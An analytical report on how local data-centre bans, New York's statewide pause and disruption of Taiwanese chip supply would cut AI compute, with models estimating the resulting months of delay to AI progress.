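# Data-centre bans and disruption of Taiwanese chipmaking as brakes on AI progress

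## How AI development uses chips and data centres

Artificial intelligence (AI) needs computing power, or compute, which developers get from chips designed for AI work. Tens of thousands of these chips operate in data centres, which are large buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, credits the growth of compute with driving AI progress since 2020. That growth requires a constant supply of new chips and new data centres to house them.

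Political opposition to data centres or a disruption in Taiwan could interrupt the supply of computing power for AI without any AI company deciding to slow down. Several governments have already paused new data centres because of such opposition. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a war, a blockade or a shortage of imported materials could disrupt production there. Some of those materials come almost wholly from Japan. The effect of such an event on AI depends first on how the supply chain works, and is a separate question from how likely the event is or whether anyone should want it.

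### From chip design to data centre

A handful of companies design almost all AI chips. Nvidia's graphics processors are the best known, but Google designs TPUs, Amazon designs Trainium chips, and AMD and Huawei also design their own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, covers these five designers, which together account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. Foundries, companies that make chips for other firms, manufacture most of the designs. The main foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

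A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits layer by layer on silicon discs called wafers. The industry labels each generation of the process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer and denser circuits. TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre generations brought in 63% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, made up 66% of the company's revenue, and smartphones made up 22%.

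An AI processor also needs very fast memory right beside it. Memory makers such as SK Hynix and Samsung stack memory chips to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and advanced packaging then joins these stacks and the processor into one unit. TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips, CoWoS, has also been a bottleneck. Demand for it was growing by about 80% a year, t.media reported from TSMC's first-quarter 2026 call, and the company was trying quickly to triple its capacity. Chips made in other countries can also depend on Taiwan for packaging. In January 2026, the chips that TSMC made in Arizona still had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging and testing, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*.

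The packaged unit sits on a substrate, a layered board that connects the silicon to the circuit board below. Substrates for large AI chips contain an insulating film (ABF) and a glass cloth that barely expands when heated (T-glass), and both come almost entirely from Japanese suppliers. Manufacturers then mount the chips in servers, fit the servers into racks and ship the racks to a data centre, where the electricity supply must be arranged in advance, often years ahead.

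Builders state the size of a data centre in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). One GW is 1,000 MW, enough to power around a million American homes. Some figures cover only the computing equipment, while others cover the whole facility. The 99 sites that Epoch AI was tracking at the end of November 2026 had a capacity of 15.7 GW for computing equipment, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other overheads.

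These links take very different amounts of time to expand. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a developer needs about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips and one to two years to build an ordinary data centre. Upgrading a fab with new equipment takes about two years. A new cutting-edge fab takes four to five years, including permits and the slow climb to full production. TSMC's planning horizon is longer because it also includes developing the manufacturing process. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in July 2026 that developing a new technology, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years.

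### What the compute does and how fast it grows

AI companies use compute mainly to train new models, to run experiments on how to make better ones, and to serve finished models to users (inference). In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, research and development took the larger share, and most of that went into experiments rather than final training runs. A company short of compute can therefore run fewer experiments, delay a training run or limit how much its users can use its models.

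Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was most common in 2023 and 2024. The conversion compares how many low-precision arithmetic operations each chip can perform per second at its peak. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Real performance can differ from these paper specifications, but no better common unit is in wide use.

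Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The total tripled during 2025, and Epoch AI expected a similar growth rate in 2026. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* reports that worldwide capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. The compute used to train a single frontier language model has grown faster, roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

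The largest sites have grown at a similar pace. In September 2024 the record holder was Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. By late November 2026 its successor in the same city, Colossus 2, had nearly 15 times as many. Epoch AI listed these five at the top:

| Site | Owner | Power for computing equipment (MW) | Compute (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
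| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

New Carlisle draws more power than Abilene but delivers less compute, because the two sites use different chips. Chips have also come to deliver more compute per megawatt over time. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record for compute has doubled every seven.

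Even the largest data centres hold a small share of the world's compute. If worldwide compute grew two- to threefold in 2026, Colossus 2 holds roughly 3% of it. Blocking or losing one site barely changes the world total, though it may matter a great deal to the company that was counting on it.

### Installed stock and new supply

Most events that could disrupt chip supply or data centres would reduce the number of chips added each year but leave those already running untouched. A moratorium on construction would not shut down existing data centres, and a blockade of Taiwan would not stop servers already running in the United States.

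At present growth rates the difference is large. The stock tripled during 2025 to 20 million H100-equivalents, so about 13 million of them arrived that year. The table extends the stock from there in three ways, in millions of H100-equivalents. The figures are arithmetic, not a forecast.

| | End of 2025 | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stock keeps tripling | 20 | 60 | 180 |
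| Deliveries stay at the 2025 level | 20 | 33 | 47 |
| Deliveries stop | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If deliveries of AI chips stopped, every model in use on the first day could still be in use two years later, and companies could keep training new models on the chips they had. AI chips generally last several years, and retirements have little effect on the total because older chips make up so little of it. The number of chips in operation would rise for a few months as those already delivered came online. But after a year the world would have a third of the compute it would otherwise have had, and after two years a ninth. A three-month halt would leave it with about a quarter less compute than it would otherwise have had.

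Many plausible events would limit the supply of chips without ending it. In the middle row, deliveries stop growing, but the stock still more than doubles in two years. Epoch AI similarly argues that flat investment can keep adding to the stock for years, while chips keep improving.

### The scarcer input sets the pace

A new AI chip does nothing until it has a powered building to run in, and a powered building without chips is an expensive warehouse. The compute that comes online in a given year is therefore the smaller of two quantities: the chips available, and the sites ready to take them. With both expressed in gigawatts, the rule is

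new compute = min(chips, sites).

Suppose that in a hypothetical year chipmakers deliver enough chips to fill 10 GW of data centres, and builders finish 12 GW of sites, leaving 2 GW of sites empty. If local opposition stops 1 GW of sites, the remaining 11 GW can still hold all the chips, so new compute stays at 10 GW. If opposition stops 4 GW, only 8 GW of sites remain, and new compute falls by 2 GW, half of the capacity blocked. A shortage that removes 4 GW of chips, however, cuts new compute by the full 4 GW, because there are no spare chips.

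Chips can be shipped elsewhere, so a processor that cannot go to one state may go to another, or to Malaysia. The relevant limit is therefore the total number of sites across every place the chips can legally and practically reach. Buyers who are short of power can also favour the most efficient chips. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its compute quadrupled. Chip supply also depends on more than the fabs, since a shortage of memory, packaging or substrates can hold up a processor that has already left the fab.

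### Chips or sites: the limit in late 2026

Whether stopping a data centre reduces compute depends on which input is scarcer, and the companies involved have given different answers. TSMC has mostly pointed to chips. In January 2026, in remarks quoted by Stratechery, Wei said that the big cloud companies, when asked about power, replied that they had planned their supply five or six years earlier and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". By June, Wei's account was more mixed. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) quotes Wei telling reporters that supply "restrictions are everywhere", and *TSMC says AI demand is straining entire supply chain, not just chipmakers* (Chen, 2026) reports that the bottlenecks Wei named that week included power, chip capacity, equipment and upstream suppliers.

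In October TSMC said that its estimate of demand still exceeded what it could make, even after allowing for power supply, data-centre construction and its customers' finances, and that it expected supply to be tighter in 2027, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. It had also sent a team to the United States to inspect progress on power and data centres. However, Wei could not say whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

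TSMC's answer calls for some caution, because its investors like to hear that demand is strong. But the company also has good reason to check that its customers will have somewhere to plug the chips in. It has committed $60 billion to $64 billion of capital spending in 2026 based on that answer, and would be left with idle fabs if it were wrong.

Yu (2026) argues the opposite in *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers*, saying that enough electricity may exist but may not arrive on time. Construction has slipped as well. A June report cited in ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026) found that builders had started work on only half of the American data centres due to open in 2026. Even the fastest large projects usually take more than a few months, so many of the sites not yet started will open late. These delays do not prove that chips are sitting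 unused, because developers may have announced more sites than the chip supply could ever fill.

One sign of a shortage of sites would be delivered chips piling up uninstalled. The little evidence available points against such a shortage, but it is a year old and comes from one company. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, took about three months to bring new hardware into service in spring 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, but a shortage of either sites or chips would raise them.

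Chips look like the tighter limit for the world as a whole, but sites are not far behind and are already the tighter limit in some places. Nobody in this exchange has quantified the gap, so the margin could be much smaller than in the invented example, and it may disappear. Wei said in January that the year's investment would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, with a significant increase in 2028 and 2029. If those fabs open on schedule but the power supply for data centres is late, a data-centre ban that would reduce compute only slightly today could reduce it much more then.

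### Four questions for any cut in supply

The effect of a ban, blockade or shortage depends on how much compute it removes, for how long, who loses it, and whether anyone can make up the loss later. The amount removed is the loss calculated using the scarcer-input rule, not the headline figure for blocked gigawatts or idle fabs. The shortfall compounds the longer the disruption lasts, because compute would otherwise have kept growing. Converting the amount and duration into months of lost AI progress takes a further calculation, because better methods can partly compensate for missing chips.

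The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them, which makes it hard to say who would lose if the supply of chips or data centres were restricted. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all the compute they used. The five leading developers together used less than half of the world's running AI compute. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems and many other uses.

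In a shortage, the richest developers can still grow by outbidding everyone else. Compute can move between developers quickly, as it did when Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent the whole of Colossus 1 from xAI, a rival developer. But the world's total compute limits how long the richest can keep outgrowing the rest. Epoch AI works through a case in which the top two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. A cut in supply would bring them to that limit sooner, but it might affect them well after it affected their smaller competitors.

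The chance of making up a loss depends largely on where in the supply chain it occurs. Chips that arrive before their data centre is ready can be stored or sent to another site, with the loss of some months of use. However, a foundry already short of capacity has little to spare for replacing wafers it never started.

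## How much time a loss of computing power costs

If compute growth halved for one year, AI progress would fall about six months behind. This estimate follows from a model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). The model is simple and has limited evidence behind it, but it converts a loss of chips into months of delay, and readers can check its assumptions one by one.

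The model measures progress by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation group METR. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group times skilled professionals on software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI, and fits a curve that predicts the AI's success rate from how long the professionals took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the AI is predicted to succeed half the time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That is the time a skilled person would need for the task, and AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster.

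### From chips to time horizon

In the first part of the model, time horizon depends on training compute and on the quality of the algorithms:

Y = F(A × C)

Here Y is the 50% time horizon, C is the compute used to train the model, and A is algorithmic efficiency. If better methods double A, a developer can reach the same time horizon with half the training compute.

The second part describes where better methods come from. Researchers find them by running experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

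rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Economists also use this equation for research in general. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments speed up the search, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate.

Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of research compute. Combining the two parts gives their main result:

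growth of time horizon = c × growth of research compute

Both growth rates are measured on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling counts equally. c is constant only if F is a power law, which means that every doubling of A × C multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues infer that c is constant from the roughly steady growth rates of time horizons and OpenAI's research compute up to 2025. If c is constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

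Research staff and spending were growing in the same years, so the two steady trends do not establish that one caused the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore tested part of the model on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models. Within each family, training compute varies widely while the algorithms are nearly the same. The test used 30 data points and a separate baseline for each combination of family and benchmark. A single slope shared across these combinations explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

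The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because every size of Llama was trained on the same body of text, which left the larger ones with less data than they could have used efficiently. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949. The slope was about 0.45, so doubling training compute with unchanged methods lengthens the time horizon by about 37%.

The fit is good across a roughly 10,000-fold range of training compute, but the data come from only two language model families, Qwen and Llama. The team inferred Qwen's time horizons from other benchmarks and measured Llama's less carefully than METR usually does. The test also covers only the first part of the model. It does not show that more experiments produce better algorithms, a link that accounts for about half of the predicted effect.

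Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending plans, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would first complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the past trend had continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow years. These long delays result from a permanent slowdown, whereas a blockade or a building ban might last months.

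### A year of slower growth and a year of none

Suppose a developer's research compute normally triples every year, as the world's stock of AI chips did in 2025. If the exponential growth rate halves for a year, compute rises only 1.7-fold, and the time horizon grows only as much as it normally would in six months. If growth then returns to its old rate, the developer stays six months behind.

The paper also considers the labour of human researchers, who would keep working during a chip shortage. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth for a year slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, a delay of 5.4 months. A year with no compute growth causes a delay of twelve months under the basic model, or nearly eleven when researchers' labour is included.

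The same reasoning works for a shortfall of any size:

delay in months = 12 × log(compute without the shock ÷ compute with it) ÷ log(normal yearly growth factor)

The table applies this rule to a lasting shortfall in research compute.

| Research compute lost | Delay if compute normally triples each year | Delay if compute normally doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 month | 2 months |
| 25% | 3 months | 5 months |
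| 50% | 8 months | 12 months |
| Two-thirds | 12 months | 19 months |

When a developer's computing power is growing rapidly, a given loss causes a shorter delay, because the developer would have passed the lower level only recently. The same loss would cause a longer delay if growth were already slowing. In 2025, Epoch AI expected such a slowdown, estimating that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using its results.

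If chip deliveries stayed at their 2025 level, the world would be about six months behind after one year and nearly fifteen months behind after two. The rule assumes that the developer's research compute falls in proportion to the world total, but a rich company might avoid this by outbidding others.

A six-month delay means a larger loss of capability when AI is improving faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for time horizons in METR's original data. That update added more long tasks and led to a faster estimate. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, puts the new estimate at tenfold growth a year, which would mean doubling every 3.6 months. A six-month delay would leave the time horizon at a little over half of what it would otherwise have been if growth followed the older rate, and at less than a third if it followed the newer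 one.

The growth rate is better established than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in mid-2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also state in the title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

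AI may also progress faster on benchmarks than in useful work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A six-month delay on METR's benchmark could therefore correspond to a longer or shorter delay in practical use.

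### Delayed effects and changing trends

The main equation describes a steady state, in which algorithmic progress has fully adjusted to the growth of compute. In reality, researchers would still find improvements with the chips they have, though more slowly as new ideas became harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues expect the adjustment to take months when compute is growing fast.

Whitfill and colleagues use a value of about 0.95 for λ/β, but the speed of adjustment also depends on β itself. If β is 1, a developer whose computing power doesn't grow for a year is about eight months behind at the end of that year, and most of the remaining four months of delay accumulate over the next two years. Measuring the delay straight after a shock would therefore understate its eventual size. The time needed to train and release a model adds a further lag.

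Progress has not been perfectly steady either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that a combined index of AI capabilities began growing 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and the wider use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. A new way of using compute can therefore speed up progress, and c can change.

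A similar discovery during a chip shortage could make the delay hard to see, but AI might still be less advanced than it would have been with the same discovery and more chips. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the faster pace will fade in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending and companies can no longer expand it so quickly.

The power-law assumption may understate the delays. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed the returns to training compute to diminish, the fit improved slightly, to an R² of 0.972, and the projected delay for one-week tasks under OpenAI's spending plans rose from two years to seven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty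 rises almost linearly with the logarithm of task length, so this irregularity affects estimates based on older models more than forecasts from today's longer horizons.

### When AI does part of the research

The basic model leaves out research labour, and even the version that includes human staff leaves out work done by AI. This matters more in late 2026 than it did when the paper appeared. Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to a METR analysis reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

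Analysts disagree about how much of that acceleration came from AI. METR attributed 80% of it to AI itself, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. Tadepalli argues that faster researchers need more experiments, which gives a company good reason to buy them more compute, and that part of the gain comes from that compute. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic may simply have got the same boost from reinforcement learning in 2025 that OpenAI got in 2024. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

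Under Whitfill and colleagues' equation, a year without compute growth would delay AI progress by about eight months if AI made effective research labour grow as fast as compute and a chip shortage did not affect that labour. The second condition is hard to meet because AI systems that do research also run on chips.

Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With labour fixed, halving research compute slows software progress by 27%. Automation can make research more sensitive to a chip shortage. If AI did all the research and the amount of AI labour also halved, progress could slow by as much as half, though probably somewhat less, because doubling the number of researchers working in parallel does not usually double their output.

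Whitfill and colleagues assume that AI cannot keep improving itself at an accelerating rate without more compute. If it could, their model would fail altogether. The chips already installed might then be enough for very rapid progress, and a cut in new supply would slow AI much less. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and thought it unlikely that Claude could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

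### Whether algorithms matter more than chips

Anthropic's account of its progress seems to weaken the case that AI progress depends on compute. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and public estimates had typically been too high. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish also credited much of the recent improvement to algorithms. A reply to a forum post by backslashN (2026) points out that the strongest models could still have used more operations, since the claim covers only most of the models.

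Broader estimates also show large gains from better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale and compares the results with training compute. According to Epoch AI's summary, the paper found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a 3.5-fold fall, with a confidence interval from about 2 to 37. Several estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* range from threefold to fourfold.

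MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure, 16 to 60 times. The figure measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed for a capability that already exists, and the frontier may advance at a different speed.

The next table shows how long a year without compute growth would delay AI progress, assuming that algorithms improve at these rates regardless of compute and that training compute normally grows fivefold a year.

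| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Estimate from | Delay if algorithms need no extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | Whitfill and colleagues | 6.7 months |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 5.7 months |
| 16 times | MIRI, low end | 4.4 months |
| 60 times | MIRI, high end | 3.4 months |

Even under this generous assumption, freezing computing power delays AI progress by several months. The delay would be shorter for a company whose training runs have grown less than fivefold a year, which may be true of Anthropic.

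However, the assumption is probably wrong, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. Many of their ideas fail, and they must run experiments to identify the good ones. OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can train a model with little compute because it has already used a great deal of compute to learn how.

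Some algorithms also deliver most of their benefit only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a method saves 10% in a small run but makes one 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a 2025 paper that attributes most of the measured progress in pretraining to a handful of such methods. If that is right, freezing the size of training runs would also prevent some algorithmic gains. Davidson expects the effect to be small in practice, given how companies probably measure their progress.

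Algorithmic improvements can thus account for most past progress and still slow down when compute runs short. A year without growth in research compute would plausibly end up delaying AI progress by six to twelve months. The upper half of that range seems more likely, because the lower half requires algorithmic research to continue almost unaffected by a shortage of experiments. Nobody has tested this by holding a leading developer's research compute flat for a year.

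### Moving chips to research

A developer can reduce the effect of a shock by giving research a larger share of its chips. OpenAI split its compute evenly between research and serving in 2025. From that split, it could raise its research compute by 50% by moving half of its serving compute to research. If compute normally triples each year, that increase equals a little over four months of growth. A year without new chips would then put OpenAI about eight months behind instead of twelve.

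Companies that already favour research have less compute to shift away from customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an illustrative company that uses 64% of its compute for research on more capable AI and 19% to serve customers. Even if it cut off every customer, it would gain less than three months, and it would lose the revenue it needs to outbid rivals for scarce chips. A company short of cash might instead sell more access to its models while prices are high, which would slow its research more than the shortage alone would.

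Larsen and Dean propose slowing AI down by moving compute away from capabilities research. They roughly estimate that capping this research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. For a cut from 64% to 15%, the rule used above gives a delay of about sixteen months in time horizon. The estimates are only loosely comparable because the milestones differ, but both imply that a large cut in research compute would delay progress by about a year.

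A developer can also protect its main training runs by running fewer experiments. Suppose its total research compute is frozen, with 10% going to training. If it triples that share to 30%, experiments fall from 90% to 70%. Under Whitfill and colleagues' equation, the time horizon still gets 40% of its normal growth that year, and the delay falls from twelve months to about seven. Epoch AI also thought that leading developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for one or two years after growth in their total compute slowed.

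This estimate may be too optimistic. It implies that developers could gain from moving compute from experiments to training even without a shortage, but they presumably have reasons for running so many experiments. In any case, developers can't keep making these shifts, because each uses up a reserve that is available only once.

### Stored chips and chips never made

A loss of computing power delays AI progress only as long as the shortfall lasts. When a ban on building data centres ends, buyers can install the chips they have stored. If chip factories stop instead, the lasting damage depends on whether the industry also stops expanding.

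The table shows three versions of a one-year shock. Each starts with 20 million H100-equivalents, a stock that would normally triple every year. Figures are in millions of H100-equivalents running at the end of each year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Delay at end of year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 60 | 180 | 540 | None |
| Chips stored in year 1, then installed in year 2 | 20 | 180 | 540 | None |
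| No chips made in year 1, but expansion continues | 20 | 140 | 500 | Under 1 month |
| No chips made and no expansion in year 1 | 20 | 60 | 180 | 12 months |

In the third row the world permanently loses 40 million H100-equivalents, but later production is so much larger that the loss soon hardly matters. This holds only if new fabs and packaging lines open on schedule while existing ones stand idle. A blockade that kept out machines and materials would probably delay the new ones too. Destruction of the fabs would be worse than the case in the last row, because they would take years to replace.

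Developers could also recover some of the lost research. If a developer's compute returned to its old trend after a flat year, then in the model (again with β equal to 1) the lost algorithmic progress would set the time horizon back by less than two months. That gap would shrink further as researchers used the additional compute to work through the ideas they had missed, though new training runs would still take time.

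Full catch-up after a building ban is far from certain. Owners would be paying for chips that earned nothing, and could cancel orders, so some of the chips that would have been stored would never be made. Owners might also give scarce power to newer, more efficient chips before the stored ones. In the example, builders would also have to find room for 160 million H100-equivalents in the second year instead of 120 million.

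Companies can sometimes build data centres quickly. Epoch AI notes that xAI finished the first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Chip production is harder to speed up. Most of the equipment for a major fab upgrade comes from the Dutch company ASML, which takes about 12 to 18 months to deliver it. The chipmaker then has to install the equipment and work up to full output.

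## Local bans in the United States and New York's statewide pause

Towns and counties decide where most American data centres can go, because they control zoning and many permits. A small-town planning board can therefore block a site even when the developer has the money, customers and chips. By March 2026 groups opposing data centres were active in 49 states, and in July New York became the first state to pause large data centres statewide. Estimates of the investment blocked or delayed exceed $100 billion a year, but many of those projects were never likely to open on time, and much less computing power is at stake than the headlines suggest.

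### What residents object to

Most complaints concern effects on the neighbourhood. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, a report on opposition up to March 2025, lists higher utility bills, water use, noise, falling property values and the loss of green space. A large site can also need new substations and power lines, which attract further objections. Residents often expect to pay for this equipment through their electricity bills. Fortune (2026) reported in June that one such resident, Lorraine McAvoy, had told local media that the utility's customers bear the cost, not the developer.

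The opposition crosses party lines. Data Center Watch found that 55% of the politicians who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts were Republicans and 45% were Democrats. Republicans may outnumber Democrats simply because most big projects are in Republican states. Opponents on the left tend to stress the environment and those on the right tend to object to tax breaks, but both worry about the power grid.

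Distrust of AI plays a smaller part in these accounts. Egan, writing for Industrial Info Resources, attributes the opposition more to the same objections communities raised to fracking, wind farms and transmission lines than to hostility to technology. If that is right, developers could win over some opponents by paying for their own power supply or building quieter cooling systems, though neither would satisfy people who object to AI itself.

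Gallup found that 70% of Americans oppose data-centre construction in their area, according to Ground News' *Study*. In an October 2026 poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

These results measure different things. People can oppose a data centre near their home and still want the country to have more of them, and an earlier survey cited by Data Center Watch found that many Americans hold roughly this view. The Ohio poll is better evidence of support for a wider ban. Ohio also has more experience of the industry than most states, with over 200 operating data centres and Meta's Prometheus site.

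### How opponents stop a project

A developer that wants to build on farmland or residential land usually needs the local government to rezone it, which gives opponents a public hearing and a vote they can try to influence. In Peculiar, Missouri, Diode Ventures proposed a $1.5 billion data centre in 2024. Residents formed a group called Don't Dump Data in Peculiar, the town's aldermen sent the plan back to a committee, and in October the town removed data centres from its zoning code.

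Developers often give up before a final vote. They withdrew four of the six blocked projects in Data Center Watch's first report, including a $400 million plan in Fauquier County, Virginia, that its developer dropped shortly before a scheduled hearing.

Approval doesn't always end the dispute either. Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million project, and the new board cancelled it. In King George County, Virginia, a newly elected board reopened the previous board's agreement with Amazon for a $6 billion project. By March 2025, opponents had filed at least three lawsuits against the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, which had already won its rezoning. Developers have also begun suing to overturn refusals, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*.

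A moratorium instead stops permits for every data centre in an area while officials write new rules. At least four Indiana counties had adopted one by April 2026. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, found that none of the four had any data centres and that the only projects planned there were at an early stage. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, tracks data-centre construction using local filings and satellite images.

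A well-funded developer can sometimes build despite a local vote. Fortune (2026) reported in May that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre and that construction began a few weeks later.

Opposition can still delay such a developer by years. Oracle and STACK Infrastructure planned a large AI campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, with its own gas-fired power plants. State officials received about 7,155 comments, ordered a public hearing and postponed their decision on the air permits. Oracle then replaced the planned turbines with cleaner fuel cells, but these needed a gas pipeline, and the State Land Office refused to let it cross state land. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the first power in 2029.

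The developers in New Mexico had also designed the plants to stay just below a pollution threshold, and the pipeline was not ready. Knuhtsen and colleagues treat local opposition as one of three causes, which slowed every step without stopping the project. They argue that opposition rarely ends a project with this much money behind it. It much more often ends a speculative proposal with no equipment on order and no agreement to connect to the grid.

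### Where the $156 billion comes from

News reports often say that local opposition has blocked or delayed either $156 billion or $162 billion worth of American data centres. Both figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the research company 10a Labs, but they cover different periods.

The $156 billion is for 2025 alone. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives it as the minimum value of projects blocked and delayed that year, though the same summary also uses $152 billion. Fortune puts the number of projects at 48 or more. The $162 billion is probably the sum of figures from two earlier reports, $64 billion up to March 2025 and the $98 billion for April to June that Egan cites. Adding $156 billion to $162 billion would count the spring of 2025 twice.

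Data Center Watch compiles its list from local media, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements. It calls a project "blocked" if the authorities refuse a permit or the developer withdraws in response to opposition, and "delayed" if it has fallen behind its original schedule but the developer is still seeking approval. Of the original $64 billion, only $18 billion was blocked.

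Even blocking a project may not reduce the number of data centres. One Arizona proposal, by the developer Tract, accounted for $14 billion of the $18 billion. Tract withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar project nearby in August, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats the new proposal as a separate project, so it still counts the old one as blocked. It also warns against blaming delays on opposition alone, because power supply, regulation and market conditions affect the same projects.

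Local opposition to data centres grew quickly in 2026. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 blocked or delayed projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. The number of opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same period.

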